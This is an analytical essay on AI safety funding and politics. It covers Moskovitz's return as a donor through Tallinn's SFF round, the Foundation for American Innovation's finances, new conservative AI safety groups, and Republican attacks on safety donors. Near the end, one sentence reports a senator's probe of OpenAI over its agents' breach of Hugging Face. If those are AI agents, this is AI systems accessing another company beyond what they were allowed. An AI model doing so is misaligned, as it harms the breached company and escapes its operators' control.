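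The 2025 increase also looks less like a rescue than the previous one. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) puts the whole round at $34.9 million, three-quarters more than in 2024, while FAI's award grew by half. FAI did about as well as comparable advocacy groups. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm received $772,000 and Encode, a youth-led AI policy group, received $516,000, but the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI, received $1.6 million.

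Good Ventures earmarked both of its grants to FAI for AI safety policy, although Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation Exit Grant* also describes the second as operational support. Tallinn's awards were for general support, so FAI could spend them on AI safety, nuclear power or office rent. Managers usually prefer unrestricted money, but it gives the donor less assurance that the safety work will continue.

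### Moskovitz returns through Tallinn's round

In 2026, Moskovitz gave $785,000 to FAI, a right-of-center AI policy group that Good Ventures had stopped funding. The donation was larger than either of the foundation's earlier grants to FAI, and it is the best evidence that he no longer objects to funding such a group.

SFF names Moskovitz as the source of the money and does not mention Good Ventures, so he may have paid personally or through another vehicle. The money did not follow the usual route from Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, to Good Ventures, so the award doesn't show that Good Ventures has changed its own rules. The award would also be easy to miss in a search of the foundation's grants.

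Nor did Moskovitz necessarily pick FAI himself. In a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, who runs the funding platform Manifund, Habryka explained the selection process, which he had helped to build:

1. Each adviser reads the applications and ranks them by where the next dollar would do the most good.
2. The donor decides how far to trust each adviser and how much money to send through each one.
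3. Software calculates which grants would result, and the donor can see what an extra million dollars would buy.
4. The donor then commits the money, reduces the amount or pulls out.

This arrangement addresses two of the complaints Moskovitz made in 2024. Other people do most of the evaluating, which saves his energy, and he can see the list before he pays, which gives him the agency he wanted. His old objection to intermediaries, that people would hold him responsible anyway, still applies because SFF publishes his name next to every group he supports. He seems to have accepted a public connection to FAI, even if somebody else suggested the group.

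Moskovitz's other awards in the round suggest that he had also become less wary of groups besides Republican ones. His awards total about $29 million across 70 entries, of which FAI's was the tenth largest. The largest, just over $3 million, went to Habryka's own organization, Lightcone Infrastructure, which had complained for two years about losing Open Philanthropy's support. He also gave $480,000 to PauseAI, a protest movement that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. A donor worried mainly about his reputation would have had reasons to remove FAI, Lightcone and PauseAI. Moskovitz may have deferred to the advisers without studying each name, but these groups were hardly obscure to him.

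The Survival and Flourishing Fund named Tallinn as the funder when it announced the round, which suggests that Moskovitz joined later. Moskovitz gave FAI $785,000, but Tallinn's award fell by $523,000 from the year before. Their combined $1,039,000 was therefore only $262,000 more than Tallinn alone had given that year.

The process may explain much of that drop. Suppose the advisers thought FAI could make good use of about $1 million and that further money would do more good elsewhere. Once Moskovitz had covered three-quarters of that amount, Tallinn's remaining dollars would go to the next group on the list. FAI would gain a second donor without doubling its funding, and some of the benefit of Moskovitz's return would go to organizations that had nothing to do with conservatives.

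Tallinn's rounds were also an imperfect substitute for Good Ventures. They normally happen once a year, and groups that can't wait rely on smaller, faster payments called speculation grants. Habryka told Chen that SFF had blocked these for all advocacy organizations in the 2026 round, delaying what he guessed was $3 million to $10 million for about 25 groups. He was planning a rival process at the time, so he had an interest in stressing SFF's faults. He did not say whether any of the groups were conservative, but a new advocacy group on the right would have faced the same delay as the others, probably with fewer donors to support it in the meantime.

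### The rest of FAI's money

Tallinn's $777,000 was a small part of the Foundation for American Innovation's (FAI) 2025 revenue. According to FAI, 56% of that year's funding came from foundations and nonprofits, 31% from industry and venture capital, and 13% from individuals. On revenue of $20 million, those shares are about $11.2 million, $6.2 million and $2.6 million.

Companies and investors therefore gave FAI roughly eight times as much as Tallinn did. FAI's list of corporate supporters and event sponsors includes the AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It also includes ExxonMobil, Uber and T-Mobile, so not all of the $6.2 million came from the AI industry. FAI doesn't publish how much each company gave, and its individual donors chose to remain anonymous.

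A few large donors must have provided most of FAI's total. FAI reported more than 150 donors in 2025, with an average gift of $145,000 but a median of $25,000. The smaller half of the gifts can't have totaled much more than $2 million, so the larger half made up about nine-tenths of the money.

Some of the growth had nothing to do with AI. The Packard Foundation's *The Foundation for American Innovation* (2025) records a two-year grant of $1.7 million for a project on reforming the federal government, more than Tallinn's awards for 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined. The Hewlett Foundation gave FAI $150,000 in general support in October 2023 and awarded $165,000 for its podcast *The Realignment* in June 2024, about a week before Good Ventures announced its cuts.

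Conservative foundations don't appear to have replaced Good Ventures in the short run. Using tax filings, Grantable found $250,000 from the Beth and Ravenel Curry Foundation and about $170,000 from the Bradley Impact Fund between 2022 and 2024. Together, these are less than half of Good Ventures' $976,000. Grantable's count is incomplete, since it misses grants from both Hewlett and Good Ventures. Conservative foundations may also have given much more in 2025, when FAI's foundation income reached about $11 million.

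FAI's list of core supporters in 2025 may also include donors advised by Open Philanthropy. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, one of Open Philanthropy's funding partners, is on the list, but most donors with accounts there have no connection to Open Philanthropy. The list also includes DonorsTrust, which holds similar accounts for conservatives and libertarians. A gift through either organization may conceal who decided to make it.

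On its *About* page, FAI writes that its supporters "have included" Coefficient Giving. That wording covers past as well as present supporters, so it probably refers to the 2023 and 2024 grants, with the funder's name updated. It isn't good evidence of a later grant.

### Older conservatives, newer groups

The Institute for Family Studies came to AI from family policy. *Institute for Family Studies (IFS)*, a profile on the conservative-run site InfluenceWatch, dates the think tank to 2009 and describes its work as promoting right-of-center policies on marriage and children. The institute's Family First Technology Initiative now works on AI. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, the initiative's director, Michael Toscano, discussed AI companions, self-harm, sexualized chatbots, and who should govern AI on behalf of families.

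Tallinn awarded the institute $295,000 in general support in 2026. Moskovitz gave it nothing in that round, but this is weak evidence that a political limit on his giving continued, because more than 40 other awards also came from Tallinn alone. These included awards to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Good Ventures already funded.

The award shows how broad the idea of AI safety had become. Good Ventures funded FAI out of concern about catastrophes such as engineered pandemics or loss of control over AI systems. A parent worried about a chatbot may want some of the same laws, such as a requirement that companies test their products, but may not share the same priorities. The field on the right grew enormously after 2024 if it includes every conservative group that worries about chatbots, but much less if it includes only groups focused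 on catastrophic risk.

The Alliance for Secure AI is closer to the traditional concerns. International Business Times' *Shifting the Narrative* reports that it started in June 2025 to educate the public, policymakers and journalists about advanced AI. Its founder, Brendan Steinhauser, was an early organizer in the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of the Obama years, according to the Wikipedia article *Alliance for Secure AI*. The group has nevertheless opposed Republican policy, campaigning against a proposed ban on state AI laws in the July 2025 budget bill and against Trump's December 2025 executive order on the same subject. It also criticized OpenAI for subpoenaing AI safety nonprofits.

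The Alliance's donors and budget are unclear. SFF's lists for 2025 and 2026 contain no award to it, so Tallinn's rounds are an unlikely source. As of November 2025, Good Ventures' published grants ran only through June, the month the Alliance opened, so they don't show whether Good Ventures was a donor.

Steinhauser founded the group four months before Good Ventures loosened its limit, so the limit did not stop every conservative from starting an AI safety organization. He may already have had other donors, or been confident of finding them. A founder without his long career in political communications might have had more trouble.

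A coalition of parents, technologists and conservative policy leaders launched another group, the Alliance for a Better Future, on March 23, 2026. According to the launch announcement, which the institute republished as *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), the group wants AI with protections for children, workers and the country. It opened with national polling and a video of parents who had testified to Congress about harm to their children. The group's donors are also unclear.

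The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit that Tallinn co-founded, also helped bring conservatives into the field. In January 2026, it invited about 90 people to a private conference in a New Orleans hotel, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). Attendees included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives and progressive organizers, and none of them knew in advance who else was coming. In March, the institute published the result, a short statement of principles called the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

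The Future of Life Institute used staff time and contacts to engage conservatives through the conference and the podcast invitation to Toscano, though neither was a grant. Habryka had accused Open Philanthropy of doing too little of this kind of work. The institute also had money to give, having contributed alongside Tallinn to several grants in SFF's rounds. If it turns out to have funded any of the newer groups, the field on the right will have depended even more on Tallinn and institutions close to him.

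### Bipartisan groups and campaign money

Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy nonprofit that deals with both parties. That was about three times what Good Ventures gave FAI. Both groups try to influence AI policy in Washington, but only FAI identifies with the right. The difference in funding fits the limit Muehlhauser described. It could also reflect a judgment that ARI, which concentrates on AI, was a better use of safety money than a think tank with half a dozen other interests.

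ARI's president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. He and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First and two super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The announcement, which ARI reposted as *New Bipartisan Super PAC Network Aims to Put the Brakes on AI*, presented them as a response to the technology industry's $100 million campaign against AI regulation.

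These super PACs provide little evidence about whether anyone replaced Good Ventures. The law forbids charitable foundations to pay for election campaigns, so Good Ventures could not have funded them under any policy. If Moskovitz wanted to support their Republican candidates, he would have to use his own money. Super PACs report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but when a donor is itself a nonprofit, the original source of the money may stay hidden.

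Election spending could still have affected the groups that Good Ventures was able to fund. It gives Republican politicians a reason to listen to people who want AI safeguards, and some of those politicians will then ask for research and draft bills. A think tank such as FAI can provide the research, and its lobbying affiliate can take up the bills.

### Did the base narrow or grow?

The group of AI safety donors funding FAI narrowed for about two years. Good Ventures and Tallinn both supported it in 2023, but by 2025 only Tallinn was known to be doing so. The total from AI safety donors held up fairly well, but it depended on Tallinn's annual grant round. If he had lost interest, FAI would have been left with none of its previously known large safety donors.

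By 2026 the funding base had widened again, and there were more groups to support. Moskovitz had returned as a funder, Tallinn had given money to the Institute for Family Studies, and at least two new conservative-led or conservative-backed organizations had opened since mid-2025. FAI's revenue was about four times what it had been in the year of Good Ventures' exit.

The amounts from known safety donors were still small compared with Good Ventures' ordinary policy giving. Seven policy grants from the foundation's and Open Philanthropy's 2025 listings total about $21 million. Tallinn's award to FAI that year was less than 4% of this total. In 2026, he and Moskovitz gave FAI and the Institute for Family Studies a combined $1.3 million, or about 6% of the same total.

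Most of the growth in FAI's budget came from elsewhere, and Republican control of Washington probably explains much of it. After January 2025, companies and foundations had an obvious reason to support a think tank that the new administration listened to. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, Federal Communications Commission chairman Brendan Carr, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, all spoke at FAI's gala that year. More than 45 sponsors, including several leading AI companies, paid for the event. FAI attributed its growth to technology's move to the center of American politics.

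The groups grew while demand for conservative AI expertise was rising, so their growth doesn't show that the limit was harmless. They might have grown faster, or put more of the new money into work on catastrophic risk, if Good Ventures had stayed.

If the foundation had continued to give FAI about $490,000 a year, the average of its two grants, FAI's revenue would have been only about 2% higher by 2025. A grant of that size would have mattered much more to a new organization. FAI's revenue in its first operating year was just over $500,000, so one such grant could have paid for almost all of its work that year.

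## Whether the decision made AI safety look like a Democratic donor's cause

The limit on right-of-center advocacy could have done political damage even if every conservative group had found other money, because Republicans might well distrust a field whose largest donor gives heavily to Democrats and turns conservative policy groups away. For the limit to have caused that distrust, Republicans would have had to know that AI safety groups shared a major donor, and the limit itself would have had to make them more suspicious of him. Several prominent Republicans and conservative critics did know about the donor, but there is very little sign that the limit affected what they thought of him.

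### Moskovitz's political donations

Moskovitz gave little to politicians before 2016. InfluenceWatch mentions only about $10,000, for Sean Eldridge, a Democratic congressional candidate married to another Facebook co-founder. In September 2016 Moskovitz and Tuna pledged $20 million to help defeat Donald Trump, and they added $15 million that autumn. The Forward's *Facebook Co-Founder Dustin Moskovitz Gives $35M to Hillary Clinton* quoted his explanation, in which he accused "the Republican Party, and Donald Trump in particular" of offering voters a zero-sum vision.

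Inside Philanthropy's *Nine Wealthy Donors Who Were Major Players in the Most Expensive Election* (2020) reported that the couple spent over $24 million in the 2016 cycle, somewhat less than they had pledged. Business Insider counted $7.7 million for 2018. For 2020, The Markup (2020) reported that Moskovitz gave more than $20 million to Future Forward, a group that supported Joe Biden.

| Election cycle | The couple's giving to Democrats | Some of the recipients |
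|---|---|---|
| 2016 | over $24 million | super PACs supporting Hillary Clinton |
| 2018 | $7.7 million | MoveOn ($3 million), Senate Majority PAC ($2 million), Real Justice PAC (about $1.9 million) |
| 2020, last few months only | roughly $24 million | Future Forward (more than $20 million) |

These amounts add up to about $56 million. *The $43 Billion Machine*, an April 2026 report by the "America First" advocacy group Bull Moose Project, puts Moskovitz's political donations much higher, at $135 million, all for Democrats. Some of the difference probably comes from earlier in 2020, since Moskovitz reportedly spent more than $50 million to elect Biden. The rest would have to come mostly from the 2022 and 2024 cycles, for which none of these sources gives a separate figure.

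In February 2024 Moskovitz met Biden at a San Francisco hotel, reportedly to discuss AI safety, and he and his wife soon gave at least $929,000 to Biden's campaign. A Republican who heard about the meeting could have seen AI safety as a Democratic donor's cause without knowing anything about Good Ventures' grants.

### What his critics noticed

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, retold it as a story about a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organization and added that Moskovitz and Tuna gave overwhelmingly to Democrats. It named four senators with Horizon fellows, two of whom, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, were Republicans.

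Muehlhauser later cited Horizon's fellows as proof that Good Ventures funded work with the right, but a suspicious conservative would have seen a fellow funded by a Democratic donor in a Republican office as part of the problem.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the complaint on July 1, 2024. In a letter to the National Science Foundation, he asked for a list of staff whom outside organizations had placed there. He wrote that Moskovitz, "a leader of the 'Effective Altruism' movement", was paying the salaries of "his fellows" at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce departments (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz sent similar requests to the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce Department and the Transportation Department (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*,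 2024).

He didn't mention Moskovitz's donations to Democrats. He grouped Moskovitz with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and argued that large technology companies were shaping Biden's AI policy to keep out competitors. The letter is strong evidence that a senior Republican knew who the patron was, but it presents Moskovitz as a tech billionaire with too much access to a Democratic administration rather than as a partisan.

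In December 2024, Habryka argued that behind-the-scenes policy work had backfired and linked to another letter from Cruz, dated November 21 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). In that letter, Cruz asked the attorney general to look into whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should have registered as a foreign agent. He wrote that the center "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy", because it listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI.

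Good Ventures was one of the center's funders, so Cruz could have made the same charge he had made in July. But he never mentioned Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy or effective altruism in the six-page letter. The letter is therefore poor evidence that Republicans saw a shared patron, though it does suggest that a Republican could place an AI safety group on the left without knowing or caring who funded it.

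By November 2025 the criticism was coming from the White House. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture. She had traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, and called Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its concerns.

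The Bull Moose Project made the most openly partisan version of the charge the following April. It put Moskovitz at the center of a network that had spent $5.9 billion, and said that 99.8% of the network's political giving had gone to Democrats. In *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, the group's president, Buzzetti, described roughly the whole sum as support for "Democrats and left-wing causes". That is badly wrong, because political giving was about $611 million by the group's own figures, roughly a tenth of the total, and much of Coefficient's money goes to causes such as malaria prevention. Buzzetti also applied the 99.8% figure only to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees, whereas the report's summary applies it to the whole donor network.

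Still, the largest donor did give to one party, and by 2026 a Republican official who followed AI policy could easily have learned this from conservative media.

### Did the limit have anything to do with it?

Cruz did not mention the limit in his July or November letter. He could hardly have known about it in July 2024, since Muehlhauser didn't confirm it publicly until that November. Sacks's complaint, as Roytburg reported it, was about groups that Open Philanthropy had funded, not groups it had refused. The summary of Bull Moose's report is also about money given. Buzzetti came closest to raising the limit when he claimed that effective altruist groups had "blocked the hiring of Republicans", but he was writing about jobs and gave no example.

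These men were looking for evidence of partisan bias, and a Democratic donor who declined to fund conservative advocacy would have supported their case. They most likely left the limit out because they had never heard of it. The confirmation was one sentence in a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum. Other critics may have picked it up.

Republicans could have noticed the limit's effects without knowing that it existed. If Good Ventures had funded half a dozen conservative groups, critics would have had a harder time describing its network as left-wing. But the grants would have had to be large to change the overall balance of funding. Open Philanthropy gave $97 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era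 AI policy* (2026). Good Ventures' two grants to FAI came to 1% of that. If Bull Moose's total is right, Moskovitz gave Democrats about $138 for every dollar his foundation gave FAI.

Determined critics might also have discounted the conservative grantees. Bull Moose accused the network of hiring a few Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover". It would presumably have said the same about a grant to FAI.

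The order of events is also evidence against the limit as a main cause. Good Ventures made its first grant to FAI in June 2023, but funding conservative AI policy work didn't prevent the attack in the Politico story that October. Sacks wrote his post in November 2025, a month after Good Ventures had loosened the limit. His timing is weak evidence by itself, because reputations can take years to change, but the suspicion clearly began before the exit from FAI.

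The limit could have mattered more to Republicans who had no firm opinion about AI safety. A Senate aide may dismiss catastrophic risk if he hears about it only from people who worked for Democrats, but if he hears about it from a conservative economist he trusts, he may never ask who funds the field. With fewer conservative groups in the field, fewer aides would have heard about the risk from someone like that economist. This effect seems plausible, but nobody has published a measure of it, and it would not show up in press releases by the field's opponents.

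### Other reasons for the suspicion

Republican criticism became more frequent between 2023 and 2026 and came from more senior figures. But AI safety also became a bigger political issue in those years, and the critics had many other things to object to.

| Criticism | Moskovitz's grants | His gifts to Democrats | Biden's AI policy | Bankman-Fried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Caller News Foundation, on the 2023 Politico story | yes | yes | no | no |
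| Cruz on AI fellows, July 2024 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Cruz on the Centre for the Governance of AI, November 2024 | no | no | yes | no |
| Sacks, November 2025, as Roytburg reported it | yes | no | no | yes |
| Bull Moose Project's summary, April 2026 | yes | yes | no | yes |

Five examples are too few to show how common each complaint was among Republicans, but they suggest that the grants Good Ventures made caused it more trouble than the ones it refused.

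Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, probably did much to divide the parties. It directed federal agencies to take more than 100 actions and required companies to report on their most powerful models and largest computing clusters. Cruz objected that Congress had never enacted these requirements. He also tied the order to "misinformation" and censorship, already sore subjects for Republicans.

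Habryka blamed the order too. In December 2024 he replied to lukeprog that it had been "a major driver of polarization of AI-risk concerns" because it mixed near-term harms with the risk of extinction. He thought it had also done a lot of good, and he said this was the judgment he was least confident about. Cruz's November letter supports his point about mixing different concerns. Cruz listed disinformation, bias and environmental damage as what AI safety advocates meant by "safety", and dismissed them together. A conservative worried about losing control of AI systems would have struggled to recognize that concern in his description.

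The order had some connection to Moskovitz's money. In September 2024 Cruz asked Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, to explain RAND's role in drafting it, according to Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). Matheny was also the founding director of CSET. While working in the Biden White House, he had hired Benjamin Buchanan from the center to help with AI policy, using a law that lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to the government.

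The Washington Examiner presented this as a possible conflict of interest, since Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. But according to its documents, the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary every month, which weakens the suggestion that a donor was simply paying for White House staff. Buchanan said that he had followed all the ethics rules and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

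The collapse of FTX in 2022 did damage that had nothing to do with conservative grantees. It gave critics a convicted fraudster to name alongside Moskovitz, and both Sacks and Bull Moose were still doing so years later. It also removed the only other donor who had seemed likely to match Good Ventures, which made the claim that the field depended on one man more accurate.

Republicans who met AI policy staff could also see that most of them leaned left, as Muehlhauser acknowledged. If the limit discouraged conservatives from starting groups, it made the field a little more one-sided. But many of the field's Democratic contacts dated from well before 2023.

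Some opponents would have disliked the field whatever its donors' politics. Pirate Wires (2026) republished an essay that attacked effective altruism for asking people to care as much about strangers as about their own children. Sacks, a venture capitalist who favored light regulation, had launched his own AI super PAC by April 2026. That month The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" for an attack on Sam Altman's home. A larger grant to FAI would not have changed the commercial interests of people who wanted fewer rules on AI.

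### Would his money have tainted conservative groups?

If Moskovitz's name was the problem, conservative groups might have been better off without his money. Coefficient made a version of this argument when it told other philanthropists that right-of-center groups benefit from recognizably right-of-center funders. Muehlhauser had also written that some organizations could "have more impact" if Good Ventures wasn't their main funder. His examples were policy groups outside the United States and groups that wanted distance from Open Philanthropy's connections to AI companies, rather than conservative groups, but the reasoning is similar.

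A grantee can also damage its donor's reputation. Moskovitz complained in 2024 that a grant had tied him to a San Francisco prosecutor. This was Chesa Boudin, whom voters elected district attorney in 2019 and recalled in 2022. People may also have connected the two men because Tuna gave about $1.9 million in 2017 and 2018 to Real Justice PAC, which works to elect prosecutors who favor criminal justice reform. That was about a quarter of the couple's reported political giving for the election cycle.

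The episode helps explain why Moskovitz might have wanted a broad rule against conservative advocacy, since an FAI employee could have defended a Trump policy unrelated to AI. But avoiding conservative groups did not stop conservatives from blaming him for other grantees. Cruz called Horizon's people "his fellows" even though Open Philanthropy had told Politico that it played no active role in choosing, training or placing them.

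The advocacy group Humans First is the best test of whether Dustin Moskovitz's money can hurt a conservative organization. It grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded early on. In March 2026, the group gathered allies of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and veterans of the climate movement in a New York church hall. A month later it relaunched as an organization of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who helped organize the January 6, 2021, rally near the White House. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that working with the left "just wasn't going to work" because the two sides operated so differently (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026).

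Conservative writers soon attacked the group as a fake. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called it a "censorship vehicle" built by the effective altruist left, and Sacks promoted a similar piece from the same publication. Berrien objected in *Fake MAGA?* that the group was using a left-wing network to organize protests. In response, Kremer said of Moskovitz, "I don't know who he is," and added that he had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years and that Humans First had separated from the center before she arrived.

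The center's known exit grant from Open Philanthropy was in October 2023, about two and a half years before the interview. Critics used the connection even though it was old and indirect. Moskovitz's advisers had told him that people would trace controversial grants back to him through any intermediary, and in this case people did. A new conservative group that took most of its budget directly from Good Ventures would have been much easier to attack.

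Even so, the attack did not isolate Kremer. On May 18, 2026, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, asked the president in a Humans First letter to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. Kremer's role as an organizer of the January 6 rally probably protected her, since few people could plausibly accuse her of secretly being a Democrat.

FAI had an even easier time. It took Good Ventures' money in 2023 and 2024 and still names Coefficient on its website, yet senior Trump officials spoke at its gala in 2025. One of them, Brendan Carr, also took part in a fireside chat that the Bull Moose Project hosted in the spring of 2026, according to the group's *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026). Carr was therefore willing to appear with both a former Moskovitz grantee and the group that called Moskovitz's network a machine. FAI had worked with conservatives for years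 before its first grant from Good Ventures, which never supplied more than 15% of FAI's annual revenue.

The credibility argument therefore applies most strongly to new groups with few other donors, which also need the money most. For an established think tank, a modest grant from Good Ventures seems to have done little harm.

A group that avoided Moskovitz would also have needed a donor whom conservatives trusted more, and the obvious candidates had problems too. Tallinn, FAI's main replacement funder, was on Weiss-Blatt's list. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports both a Republican and a Democratic super PAC. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reported that Anthropic was the group's only publicly disclosed donor. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was in open conflict with the Trump administration. Bull Moose reported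 that Trump had barred the company from federal agencies and called its leaders "Leftwing nut jobs". Anthropic's money might have damaged a conservative group more than Moskovitz's would have.

### Republicans take up AI risk

The attacks on safety donors did not stop Republican interest in AI regulation. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*, relaying a Washington Post report, described a revolt in the president's base against his Silicon Valley supporters. In September 2026 Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opened a probe of OpenAI over its agents' breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bull Moose itself complained that the effective altruist network was promoting laws like California's SB 53, an AI safety law, in Utah, Nebraska, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee. Republicans control all five legislatures, so such a law would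 need their votes to pass.

Many of these conservatives came to the subject for reasons that had little to do with catastrophes. Kremer said she was alarmed by chatbots that manipulated children or helped people kill themselves, and by how much AI companies were spending on lobbying. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* described a protest against a data center in Kenilworth, New Jersey. One of its organizers, who cared about the data center, had joined after seeing a Facebook ad and had never heard of Kremer's role in the January 6 rally.

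Public opinion gives the field some room to win support on the right. Sacks cited a survey in which only 39% of Americans thought the benefits of AI outweighed the harms, compared with 83% of people in China, and he blamed "propaganda money". Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the risks that billionaires talked about. If he is right, safety donors can't have created much of the distrust. The national figure doesn't show how Republicans and Democrats differ, however, or whether either party's voters have any opinion of Moskovitz.

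This suggests that Republican interest in AI risk did not depend on Good Ventures funding right-of-center groups. That interest grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, when the foundation was funding few or none of them. But the wider field that Moskovitz paid for may have helped. Humans First began as a project of one of his former grantees, and it wants powerful models to need government approval before release, which is close to what many safety researchers want.

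If the limit did political damage, it probably did so in 2024. Conservatives were organizing against Biden's order that year, and Cruz was encouraging his colleagues to associate AI safety with censorship and foreign regulators. A few more groups on the right could have argued that a person can oppose the order's rules on bias and still want protection from an AI-designed pathogen. FAI could make that case, but Good Ventures gave it an exit grant the same month Cruz sent his first letter.
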